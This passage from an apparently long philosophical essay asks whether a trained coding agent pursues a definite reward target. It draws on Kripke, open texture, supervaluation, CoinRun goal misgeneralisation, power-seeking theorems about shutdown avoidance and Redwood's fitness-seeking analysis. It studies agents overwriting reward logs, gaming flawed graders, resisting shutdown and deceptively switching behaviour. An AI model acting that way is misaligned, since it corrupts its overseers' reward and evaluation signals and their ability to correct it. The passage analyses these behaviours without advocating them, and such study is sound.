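These small models answer without tools or written working, and the researchers say that this kind of network is capable of longer addition. Kripke's sceptic would add that calling the result failed addition assumes the model was trying to add. Still, the difference between failing at addition and computing quus matters for the coding agent. If the agent found an open log and produced gibberish, developers would have found a limit to its competence. They would have much better evidence that it was pursuing the signal if it found several effective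 ways to change the entry to a 1.

### Whether alignment is impossible

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses a puzzle of this kind to argue that nobody can reliably interpret or align a language model. He compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its goals. All the evidence before that date fits both functions. The date has passed, but a later one could replace it.

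This argument is about what researchers can know. It assumes that the model has learned one function or the other, which Kripke's sceptic denies. If the sceptic were right, there would be no hidden fact about which function the model had learned, though the model might still behave terribly.

Arvan is right that a finite set of tests can't guarantee good behaviour in every future situation. No test has given a model actual control of humanity's critical infrastructure, and a model may behave differently if it detects a simulation. But once a network's weights are frozen, the date or a sign of its new power can affect it only through its input, and any weights that would make it respond by lying are already there. Researchers can supply possible triggers and look for the mechanism that would detect them. They can't try every trigger, but their findings can still raise or lower the estimated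 probability of a dangerous response.

Arvan also emphasises that infinitely many misaligned functions fit any body of evidence, but this doesn't make misalignment probable. Suppose we give a 0.5% chance to the function that switches to lying next year, 0.25% to the one that switches the year after, and keep halving the probability for each later year. These infinitely many probabilities add up to only 1%. Whether they are sensible depends on how training shapes networks, which we can't learn by counting functions.

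The same reasoning would undermine Arvan's remedy. His Scientific American article recommends managing AI as we manage people, through police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But every record of people or machines responding to deterrence also fits the hypothesis that they will respond until next January and then stop. If past evidence can support confidence in deterrence despite this, it can also support some confidence in a well-tested model.

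### More episodes do not answer the sceptic

Kripke's argument was originally about people. If it shows that the coding agent has no definite target, it also shows that the agent's developers had none, so there is no definite fact about whether they wanted working programs.

The argument is just as strong once the candidate targets no longer coincide. Take the commuter whose 8:05 train has always been both the fastest and the emptiest. If the timetable changes and she then chooses a crowded fast train over an empty slow one for ten years, we would ordinarily conclude that she cares about speed. The sceptic can reply that she cares about speed for those ten years and about avoiding crowds from then on. The sceptic can reply in the same way about the coding agent's choices with flawed graders and open logs.

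So the argument can't support the view that an agent has no definite target before its first separating episode but acquires one afterwards. Defending that view requires a reason that applies only before the episode. One possible reason is that the network has a single internal state for both the verdict and the signal, which later experience could split in two. This may be true of one network but not of another trained on the same episodes, which might already have a separate state for each.

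## What the first separating episodes reveal or change

If a target remains undetermined until the first separating episode, something in that episode must determine it. What an episode can determine depends on whether the network is still learning.

When a network's weights are frozen, its response to a flawed grader or a log it can overwrite only reveals a disposition it already had. Overwriting one log may make it more likely to overwrite another later in the same conversation, but its weights already determined that tendency too.

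In its first separating episode, a network that is still learning acts before its weights are updated. That action comes from weights trained only on episodes in which the candidate targets coincided, so it reveals a disposition the network already had. The update then changes the weights, and a slightly different network makes the next choice. If the episode creates a new fact about the target, it does so through the update.

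### One update after a flawed grader

Suppose the first agent in the three-weight model has finished training on coinciding episodes with weights (1.7, 1.4, 1.9). Its developers resume training with one flawed-grader episode, a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0.5. The incorrect program's predictions minus the correct program's are d = (1, 1, −1). As before, the log-odds of the incorrect program are 1.2, so its probability P is 0.7685.

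The REINFORCE rule changes the weights by (r − b)e. If the agent writes the incorrect program, e is (1 − P)d, or 0.2315d. If it writes the correct one, e is −Pd, or −0.7685d.

Suppose first that the update reads the log. The incorrect program earns 1, so r − b is 0.5 and the weights change by

0.5 × 0.2315 × (1, 1, −1) = (0.116, 0.116, −0.116)

Each of the three changes raises the log-odds of the incorrect program by 0.116. Together they raise the log-odds from 1.2 to 1.547, and the agent's chance of following the signal and the grader from 77% to 82%. If the agent writes the correct program instead, the log records 0 and r − b is −0.5. The two minus signs cancel, so the weights change by 0.384 in the same directions, which raises the log-odds to 2.353 and the chance to 91%. This change is larger because the agent took the less likely action.

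Now suppose that the infallible programmer scores the episode by its outcome. The correct program earns 1, the incorrect one earns 0, and every change has the opposite sign. The log-odds fall to 0.853 if the agent wrote the incorrect program and to 0.047 if it wrote the correct one, which gives chances of 70% and 51%. (The agent's first prediction is still about the log entry, although the update no longer reads it.)

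| Update reads | Program written | New weights | Sides with flawed grader | Overwrites log after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update yet | – | 1.70, 1.40, 1.90 | 77% | 17% |
| Log | incorrect | 1.82, 1.52, 1.78 | 82% | 18% |
| Log | correct | 2.08, 1.78, 1.52 | 91% | 23% |
| Programmer's inspection | incorrect | 1.58, 1.28, 2.02 | 70% | 15% |
| Programmer's inspection | correct | 1.32, 1.02, 2.28 | 51% | 12% |

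Throughout the original training, it made no difference whether r came from the log or from the programmer. This is the first episode in which it matters, so two identical networks become different after it if they get r from different sources. Although the agent's own weights produced its action, the developers determined the direction of the change by choosing what to score.

The first two entries of d are equal, so the signal's weight and the verdict's weight always change by the same amount. The signal's weight is therefore 0.3 higher than the verdict's in every row of the table, and would remain so after a thousand flawed graders. The chance of overwriting the log changes only because the outcome's weight changes.

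A crashed script would separate the signal from the verdict. The difference between overwriting the log and making the repair would then be (1, −1, −1). If the update counts a missing log entry as 0, one such episode widens the gap from 0.3 to 1.13 when the agent overwrites the log, and to 0.47 when it makes the repair. Each kind of episode affects only the differences it exposes, so no single first episode settles the whole question.

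Over many attempts at the same flawed-grader task, the baseline cancels out, and the average change in the weights is P(1 − P)d when the update uses the log. The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the agent is equally likely to write either program. It is 0.178 for the first agent, and only 0.001 for an agent that writes the incorrect program once in a thousand attempts. If that last agent made its attempts in groups of sixteen, 98% of the groups would contain no incorrect program, and under GRPO it would learn nothing from them. A strong preference can therefore persist through many separating episodes because the agent so rarely tries the alternative.

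### A coin that was always at the end

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

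The researchers then stopped training the agents and put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal. The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, whereas the responses of McCoy's hundred language models to swapped sentences varied. Something in the network or the training method seems to have made the agents more likely to learn to move right than to reach the coin, even though the reward during training did not distinguish between the two.

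An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so it is hard to tell how much the coin mattered to these agents. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a policy of moving and jumping to the right at random got it in 55.5%. They suggest that the agent's skill at surviving may explain the whole difference. In one level, with the coin in view behind it, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

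"The end of the level" turned out to cover two goals that had also coincided in training, reaching the end wall and moving right. The agents had a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. Someone who inferred the agent's target from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

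Langosco and colleagues also trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. When that share was just 2%, the agents were much better at pursuing the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. A few separating episodes can therefore have a large effect. But these agents met separating levels during their main training. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to an agent that learned to run right before it found any coins in other places, so we can't tell from it whether separating episodes settle an open target or replace a definite one.

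Small separations may not be enough to change an agent's behavior. In a related experiment, the researchers trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, probably because going to the corner first adds few steps when the cheese is nearby.

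Which candidate target an agent pursues also depends on details that people wouldn't normally consider part of the goal. Agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape mattered more than colour in their mazes.

### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young studied what happens when an existing agent receives further training. They trained twelve agents, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red diamond. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They also trained other agents with a second, worthless object in the maze. They tested each frozen agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects.

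The agents' choices were fairly coherent, even though nothing in training required this. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, assuming that an agent is more likely to choose a higher-scoring object. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring object was the more frequent choice. The agents therefore had something like a ranking of objects they had never had to choose between before, which counts against the idea that their preferences were simply undetermined until the first choice.

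The second stage of training added to these preferences more than it replaced them. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. But an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained on red crosses alone.

Their equations explain why, because each stage changes only the values that contribute to its own goal and stops at the ceiling on that goal's total value. Suppose every feature is equally strong, all values start at 0 and the ceiling is 4:

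| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross is already worth 2 because it is red. Training adds the 2 still needed to reach the ceiling, split equally between red and cross, and the value of diamond stays at 2. If the agent then has to choose between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the log-odds of the diamond are 2 − 1 = 1, so it picks the diamond 73% of the time it reaches either. It prefers the shape of its first goal even though its latest training rewarded only crosses.

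The reward curve may not show this. When the goal changed, the agents' average reward often fell and then recovered, but sometimes it didn't fall, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. A developer watching only the reward might conclude that the agent had been pursuing the new goal all along.

The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on history, but less on its order. The model that Brown and Young propose correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the latest stage was right in 77.3%, and one that treated both stages as simultaneous was right in 87.1%. Order did matter in particular cases where the two goals shared a feature. These results come from small networks in simple mazes, so they are at best a guide to what to look for in a language model.

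### Meanings that later events settle

A trained agent's target might be open in the way that the meaning of some words seems to be. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann proposed that most of our concepts for things in the world have "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the thing determine whether the word applies. Waismann's example is a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

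Simon Blackburn's example is closer to the coding agent. The woman who produces an egg, the woman who carries the foetus and the woman who rears the child were once normally the same person, adoption and step-parenting aside. Reproductive technology can make them three different people. Blackburn thinks it is then fruitless to ask which is the "real" mother, because the word isn't suited to the new circumstances. The signal, the verdict and the intended outcome also coincide until something separates them, so a developer who said during training that the agent "wants to succeed" had no reason to specify which kind of success.

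Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. We can make "tall" precise by choosing a height, but we can't settle in advance how a word applies to a case nobody has thought of. Shapiro and Roberts note that when such a case arises, people can decide it either way, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

But this shows only that the developer's word is open. The surrogate's biology is definite, and so is the probability that the coding agent will overwrite a log. One criticism of Waismann in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* is that he doesn't satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. That distinction matters here because the developers could lack a word for the agent's target, or not know what it is, without the target itself being open. For the target to be open, the agent would need an internal state that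 plays the part of the word, such as a single state for success.

Mark Wilson devised a case in 1982 in which the first encounter with a new kind of object appears to settle whether a word applies to it. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, tells a version about islanders who call the birds on their island "aves". Birds are the only flying things there, and the islanders believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. If an islander named Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off, he concludes that other things can fly too. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

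Jackman agrees with Edwin. He holds temporal externalism, the view that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. He says a word's meaning is settled at a given time if it is the same in every possible future from then on. If the future is open, the meaning of "ave" is unsettled before the aeroplane arrives. Afterwards, it is settled that the word meant "flying thing" (or "bird") all along. Jackman denies that this involves causes acting backwards in time. Clinton's re-election in 1996 made a 1995 prediction of it true, but it didn't cause anything in 1995.

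Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, accepts that past use contributes to what a word means but denies that future use does. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, which credits the example to Wilson, objects that Edwin can think his understanding never changed only if he had a stable background belief about aves, and that this belief would somehow have to include events that hadn't yet happened. That requirement seems too strong, because a person can be ready to revise a belief without any idea of what will prompt the revision. Jussi Haukioja's defence, in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), relies on this kind of readiness. Speakers are disposed to reassess their earlier use of some words when they learn how people used them later, and this disposition is what counts, even if they never learn of the later use.

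The same is true of Edwin's two responses. Before any aeroplane arrives, it is already settled that he would call a flying one an ave and deny that a grounded one is. The only question that may still be open is which of the two responses counts as following what he meant.

Developers can also copy a network just before its first separating episode, which nobody could do with Edwin. They can then train one copy on scores from the log and the other on scores from the outcome until the copies reliably make different choices. If later events determined the earlier target, the original network would have been pursuing both candidates, since both futures happened. Jackman's account assumes that only one future happens. Anyone giving an account of targets would need some other way to choose between the copies, or would have to accept that their later training reveals nothing about what the original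 pursued.

Nicholas Shea's account of how feedback produces content avoids this problem because later feedback doesn't change the content of earlier states. As Landau and Keren report, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content when the lightning created him, but could acquire it once he began to learn from success and failure. The coding agent has already had plenty of feedback, but none of it distinguished a pass from a working program. On this account, feedback that does distinguish them could give the agent's states more specific content from then on. A frozen network receives no feedback that could stabilise anything in its weights. If its content were unsettled at the end of training, it would stay unsettled however many logs the agent overwrote.

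### Open before, or definite and then replaced

An agent that pursues the outcome after its first separating episodes may have had no target before them, or a different one. On the dispositional account, the three-weight model contains both kinds of agent.

Suppose the earlier class of inputs has equal shares of flawed graders and crashed log scripts, and the threshold for having a target is 75%. Before any separating episode, the first agent chooses in line with the verdict 80% of the time, so the verdict is its target. If the infallible programmer then scores a flawed-grader episode in which the agent happens to write the correct program, the agent chooses in line with the verdict 70% of the time and with the outcome 68% of the time, so it has no target. After a second such episode, whichever program it writes, it chooses in line with the outcome 78% or 79% of the time, so the outcome is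 its target. The agent therefore had a definite target before the first separating episode and lacked one only between the first and the second.

A second case fits the claim of openness much better. An agent with weights of (1.25, 1.25, 2.5) writes working programs as often as the first agent does in training, but with a flawed grader it is exactly balanced between verdict and outcome, choosing in line with each 71% of the time. At a threshold of 75%, it therefore has no target. Suppose that, because of a lenient reviewer, either program gets a 1 in the log. With a baseline of 0.5, the update then strengthens whichever program the agent writes. If it writes the incorrect one, it ends up choosing in line with the verdict 79% of the time. If it writes the correct one, it ends up choosing in line with the outcome 81% of the time. Both figures are above the threshold, so a single random draw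 has given the agent a target, much as Edwin's first sight of an aeroplane settles how he uses "ave".

This outcome depends on the developers' choice of baseline. If they used the average reward of a group of attempts, every attempt would score zero and the agent would stay balanced. But the balance needn't be a rare accident, since a network that makes one combined prediction for the signal and the verdict can also be evenly balanced.

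So episodes in which the candidate targets coincide sometimes fix a target and sometimes leave it open. With a threshold of 90%, however, neither agent has a target before or after these episodes, so there is none to replace. Anyone who claims that an episode settled or replaced a target has to state the standard they are using.

For a real network, the most direct test is to save the weights before the first separating episode and run the saved version on many flawed graders and open logs. If it already chose consistently, later training that reverses its choices has replaced a disposition, whereas there was less to replace if its choices were evenly split on each input. An even split across different inputs doesn't show that there was less to replace, since the agent that followed the tests in exercises and corrected its programs for hospitals had a firm preference in each setting.

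Traces of an earlier preference would be further evidence of replacement. In Brown and Young's agents, diamonds kept their value after training on crosses. If developers trained an agent to produce working programs even when the graders were flawed, they could check whether it still pursued approval in situations that the new training didn't cover. The agent's account of its past would be much weaker evidence. Edwin sincerely reports that he has always meant the same thing, but he would report this in either version of the story. Two copies of a model might likewise both report that they had always wanted what their latest training rewarded.

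Learning speed is also a poor test. The balanced agent learns fastest, but one with a mild preference learns almost as fast. Speed also depends on the step size and on how strongly the network represents each prediction.

### An agent that can find out what its reward is

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider a different kind of agent, which doesn't know exactly what its reward depends on and can experiment to find out. Such an agent might think its reward is equally likely to follow the log or the grader's verdict. It may still have a definite target, which is to get as much reward as possible, whatever the reward depends on. Similarly, someone can want to thank an anonymous donor without knowing who the donor is.

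Suppose this agent will face ten episodes in which it can either overwrite the log or win the grader's approval, but not both. If it never sees its reward, it can only guess, and it expects 5 rewards in total. If it sees its reward after each episode, it learns from the first one which hypothesis is right. It then expects half a reward from that episode and 9 from the rest, or 9.5 in total. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 4.5 rewards to see its reward.

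The agent in the three-weight model doesn't reason like this. It has no estimate of what its reward depends on, and it never chooses an action in order to learn, though an update can change its weights after an episode. A language model could still run experiments if the log or the grader's comments appeared in its prompt.

Armstrong and colleagues built a system for CoinRun that lies between these two kinds of agent. It learned from ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere. A proprietary algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The system could then show a person one image for each hypothesis and ask which was correct. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained on that hypothesis for another 100,000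 steps and got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels. A cautious version, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%.

The researchers say that the system solves the problem without reward information from the new levels. That is true of the cautious version, but the other version gets one bit of reward information from the person's answer, which identifies the correct reward. It also isn't clear that the agent had a definite target it was trying to discover. The designers built in the search for rival hypotheses, and the person's answer determined which one the agent would train on. If the person had chosen the other image, the same agent would presumably have learned to run to the right.

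An agent with a definite but unknown target should seek information about its reward, give something up to get it, and change its behaviour based on what it learns. An agent whose target is not yet definite lacks this reason to investigate. If a coding agent made a harmless change to a log, checked whether its score had moved, and then used what it had learned in a different task, its developers would have good evidence that it was pursuing reward before it knew where the reward came from.

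## Which predictions about reward-seeking AI survive an indeterminate target

"This coding agent will seek reward" is both a claim about what the agent pursues and a forecast of what it will do. If there is no fact about whether the agent pursues the reward signal, the grader's verdict or the intended outcome, the claim may be neither true nor false when the three favour different actions, which is when developers most want a forecast.

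Even if an agent's reward target is indeterminate, its behaviour is definite once its weights are fixed. The indeterminacy can therefore undermine only predictions inferred from an assumed target, and some of those survive because every candidate target implies them.

### Predictions that hold for every candidate

Philosophers often deal with vague words by supervaluation. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) applies it to cases where "the facts run out". Some reddish-orange patches are neither clearly red nor clearly not red. There are many acceptable ways to draw the line, which Williams calls sharpenings, but none counts a patch as red while excluding a redder one. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. So "this patch is red" can be indeterminate even though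 "if this patch is red, the redder one is too" is determinately true.

For the coding agent, each candidate target is a sharpening. To predict behavior from a target, we also have to assume that the agent understands its situation and is good at getting what it pursues. The table sorts five predictions under these assumptions. The second concerns a case where a scheduled restart will erase the agent's draft before the grader sees it, and the agent can postpone the restart without losing anything.

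| Prediction | If the target is the signal | If it is the verdict | If it is the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a working program when the tests are sound and the log is closed | true | true | true | true |
| Postpones the restart | true | true | true | true |
| Writes the incorrect program for the flawed grader | true | true | false | indeterminate |
| Overwrites an open log when a repair has even odds | true | false | false | indeterminate |
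| Writes the correct program for the flawed grader and, in another episode, overwrites the open log | false | false | false | false |

The restart did not occur in training, so the prediction about it extrapolates beyond what the agent was trained on. The last prediction combines two claims that are each indeterminate, but it is false because no single target favours both actions.

Williams also defines a claim's degree of truth as the share of sharpenings on which it is true. If the three targets count equally, "it will follow the flawed grader" is true to degree 2/3 and "it will overwrite the log" to degree 1/3. These degrees are not the probabilities of the actions. The second agent in the three-weight model follows the flawed grader 31% of the time and overwrites the log in this case 18% of the time. It would also do both things in the last row about 13% of the time, because it doesn't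 pursue any one target reliably enough for the assumption of competence to hold.

The results depend on which targets count as admissible. If Kripke's sceptic can add targets that switch when training ends, almost every action will be wrong on some admissible target, so almost no prediction about the agent's behaviour after training will be determinately true. Anyone who uses supervaluation here needs a separate reason to exclude such targets.

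Under supervaluation, the statement "the agent pursues the signal, the verdict or the outcome" is also true, because it is true on each sharpening, even if there is no fact about which one the agent pursues. Someone who thinks the agent is a collection of habits with no target should reject that statement, so the method suits an agent with an indefinite target better than one with no target.

### When the word "reward" is indefinite

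The forecaster's word can be indefinite even if the agent's target is definite. In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Isaac Newton's word "mass" partially denoted two quantities that relativity distinguishes. One is rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and the other is relativistic mass, which grows with a body's speed. On this view, a sentence of Newton's about mass is true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass, so it is neither true nor false.

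People who discuss AI systems rarely have to say whether "reward" means the verdict or the number that the update uses, so the word plausibly denotes each of them partially. Suppose an agent definitely pursues the verdict and would never touch the log. "It pursues reward" is then true on one reading and false on the other, even though the agent has a definite target. Saying "it pursues the verdict" removes the problem. More careful wording wouldn't help if the agent had a single internal state for success and nothing determined what that state stood for.

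### An unknown target and no target

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's target can assign a probability to each candidate. But if there is no fact about the target, it is unclear what those probabilities would be about. Williams explores this problem with the Cabinet, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha enters the Cabinet, a person called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Before entering, Alpha, who is entirely selfish, can either invest some money, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party.

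Williams sets the value of investing at 100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if not, and the value of refusing at 10 and −90 in the same two cases. If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so Alpha should invest. But the Cabinet provides no chances to use as weights. Alpha should be certain of surviving on one sharpening and certain of not surviving on the other, so Williams represents Alpha's opinion by the set of both probabilities, 1 and 0, rather than by a compromise of 0.5. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening. Under another rule, Randomize, Alpha chooses at random, and the probability of each option equals the share of sharpenings that favour it.

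Following these rules can lead to strange decisions about an AI system. Suppose a company has promised to give a coding agent whatever it was pursuing in training, and the only remaining candidates are the signal and the outcome. Keeping the promise is worth 100. Entering a 1 in the log costs 1, and paying a programmer to finish the agent's program costs 20.

| Option | Value if the target is the signal | Value if it is the outcome | Expected value at even odds |
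|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a 1 in the log | 99 | −1 | 49 |
| Finish the program | −20 | 80 | 30 |
| Do both | 79 | 79 | 79 |

If the target is unknown and the odds are even, the company should do both, but if the target is indeterminate, Caprice forbids doing both because it isn't the best option on either sharpening. Williams considers this refusal to compromise characteristic of the account, and presents the account as a model of how one might decide, without arguing that everyone must decide this way. In the company's case, the ban on hedging seems a reason to doubt the model, because doing both loses at most 20 and avoids a loss of about 100. Philosophers still disagree about such decisions. Bales (2017), for example, gives a counterexample to two earlier accounts of what to do when it is indeterminate whether an option is permissible.

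Most forecasts avoid the problem of an indeterminate target because they are about what the agent will do rather than what it wants. Even a forecast with indeterminate wording can have a single probability. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between heads and tails. The probability that a fair coin will land hails is 0.5 whichever of the two it means.

The belief that an agent has a target should affect how a forecaster learns from its behaviour. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the agent has a target and thinks it is equally likely to be the signal or the outcome. If the target is the signal, the agent will overwrite 95% of open logs, and if it is the outcome, the agent will overwrite 5%. The forecaster therefore gives a 50% chance that the agent will overwrite the first open log. If it does, the probability that its target is the signal rises to 95%, and the probability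 that it will overwrite a different kind of open log rises to 90.5%.

Another forecaster thinks the agent has a set of unrelated habits, so its choice in one kind of case is no evidence about its choice in another. This forecaster also starts at 50% but stays there. The two forecasters give the same probability for the first log and differ by 40 percentage points on the next, so a handful of varied cases could show which of them understands the agent better.

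### A theorem about every goal that fits training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make a prediction from a set of goals rather than a single goal. They define a goal as a list of numbers giving the reward for each possible state. A goal belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action is the best one for that goal. For an agent trained on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end.

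The agent then finds itself in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that it visits only once, whereas carrying on can lead to states that it can revisit indefinitely. Krakovna and Kramar assume that:

- the agent has learned a goal, which training in effect picks at random from the set
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative
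- the agent gives enough weight to later rewards
- the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a goal assigns 30 to the final state, and 2, 1 and 0 to three other new states. The agent can reach any of those three in one step and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a state is worth 10 times its reward (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). The best alternative to shutting down is therefore worth 20, and shutting down is worth 30, so the agent should shut down.

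Swapping the 30 with the 2 gives a new goal that fits the training record just as well as the old one, because the agent never visited either state in training. Under the new goal, staying in the state that now has the 30 is worth 300 and shutting down is worth only 2, so the agent should carry on. Swapping the 30 with the 1 or the 0 has the same effect. So for every goal that favours shutting down, at least three favour carrying on. With n states of this kind instead of three, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, leaving ties aside. That is 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

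Under supervaluation, "the agent will avoid shutdown" is still indeterminate, because some of the goals favour shutting down. The fraction n/(n + 1) is at best the prediction's degree of truth. It is a probability only if the agent has one definite goal and every goal in the set is equally likely to be that goal.

Alex Turner, whose earlier theorems Krakovna and Kramar build on, accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but thinks real trained networks don't satisfy those assumptions. A trained policy need not have learned any goal in the set, because updating a network's weights with reward doesn't by itself make the network maximise a reward function of its own.

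Turner's example is the maze network that learned to find cheese near the top right corner. The training record doesn't limit what a goal can reward in new kinds of maze, so the set of goals that fit it includes one that rewards only the bottom-left square in those mazes. Most goals in the set have nothing to do with cheese or the top right, and one drawn at random would almost never have produced the network's actual behavior. Turner had predicted that the network would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese there, because both had regularly accompanied reward.

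Krakovna replied that the set is meant to predict only the tendency to avoid shutdown, and that an agent with motivations like those Turner described would probably have that tendency too. Krakovna granted that learning a goal from the set is a strong assumption, and said the result wasn't intended for language models. Another participant argued that the network doesn't have to represent a reward function, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising one. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports Turner on this point.

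It is also hard for an agent to behave as if it were maximising a reward function on every training episode. The agents in the three-weight model write a broken program 0.7% of the time, so their behaviour in training is not fully optimal for any goal that prefers working programs.

The assumption of a random draw matters even more. Once the grader has judged a program and the entry is in the log, none of the three candidate targets gives the coding agent a reason to resist shutdown, but a random goal from the training-compatible set probably would. The prediction about the restart is narrower and needs weaker assumptions. Under each of the three targets, the agent has a reason to keep the machine running until it has submitted its program, and this can be checked one target at a time.

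### What a reward-seeker does when nobody gives a reward

Forecasters of AI risk already reason from several possible targets at once. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* covers a family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations. They include seeking reward on the episode or return on an action, and seeking to be the model that does the work in deployment.

Some predictions hold for all of these motivations. An agent with any of them will try to do well only where someone might check, so its work on problems that are hard to check may look much better than it is. Other predictions hold for only some of the motivations. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI system control over its own reward in an isolated environment. An agent that seeks reward on the episode should accept if it believes the offer, revealing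 that it seeks reward. An agent that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to replace it.

If an agent has no definite target within the family of candidates, the forecast about work that is hard to check survives, but the forecast about honest tests doesn't. If the intended outcome were also a candidate, the first forecast would become indeterminate too, because an agent that wants working programs has a reason to fix bugs that nobody will find.

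Developers usually give a model no reward after training, and Alex Mallen of Redwood sees "genuine ambiguity" in what a reward-seeker would do then. It might condition on being in training, which Mallen says means it would imagine the most likely way it could be in training, however strong the evidence against this, and act accordingly. Otherwise, it would care less about reward as it became more confident that nobody was training it, and its other motivations would have more influence.

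With a flawed grader, the agent whose weights are 3.1 on the signal, 0 on the verdict and 1.9 on the outcome writes the incorrect program 77% of the time in training, because the log-odds of that program are 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2. If the agent conditions on being in training, the rate is the same in deployment. If it doesn't condition, and assigns a 20% probability to being in training, we might multiply the signal's weight by 0.2. The log-odds would then fall to 0.62 − 1.9 = −1.28, and the agent would write the incorrect program 22% of the time.

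Mallen argues that one reason to expect conditioning is that an agent without it would sometimes slack off in training because it wrongly thought it was deployed. But this pressure may be weak. If the agent later becomes more confident that it is deployed than it ever was during training, then training never penalised what it does at that level of confidence.

In deployment, the reward signal also splits into further candidate targets. Once the log is no longer used for training, an agent might pursue the number in the log, the number that training would have used, or a chance to be trained again. Mallen adds that the concept of reward applies poorly to many situations that a more powerful AI might consider, such as having full control of its own reward process. Redwood Research warns that an agent whose aim makes no sense in deployment might start reflecting on what it is doing, with unpredictable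 results.

Two networks can both count as reward-seekers based on their behavior in training and still be disposed to act differently once the reward stops. To find out how a network would act then, developers have to test it in realistic deployment conditions. They could also continue training during deployment, so that there would still be a reward to seek.

### Whether reward hacking shows that models pursue reward

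In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces agents that value reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* described models that reason about how their work will be evaluated and purposely take unwanted actions to get high reward. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. An agent might try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting it. Or it might do what Anthropic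 calls specification gaming and satisfy the letter of its training but not the spirit, for example by writing a program that simply contains the expected test answers. Turner argued that nearly all the observed cheating was specification gaming.

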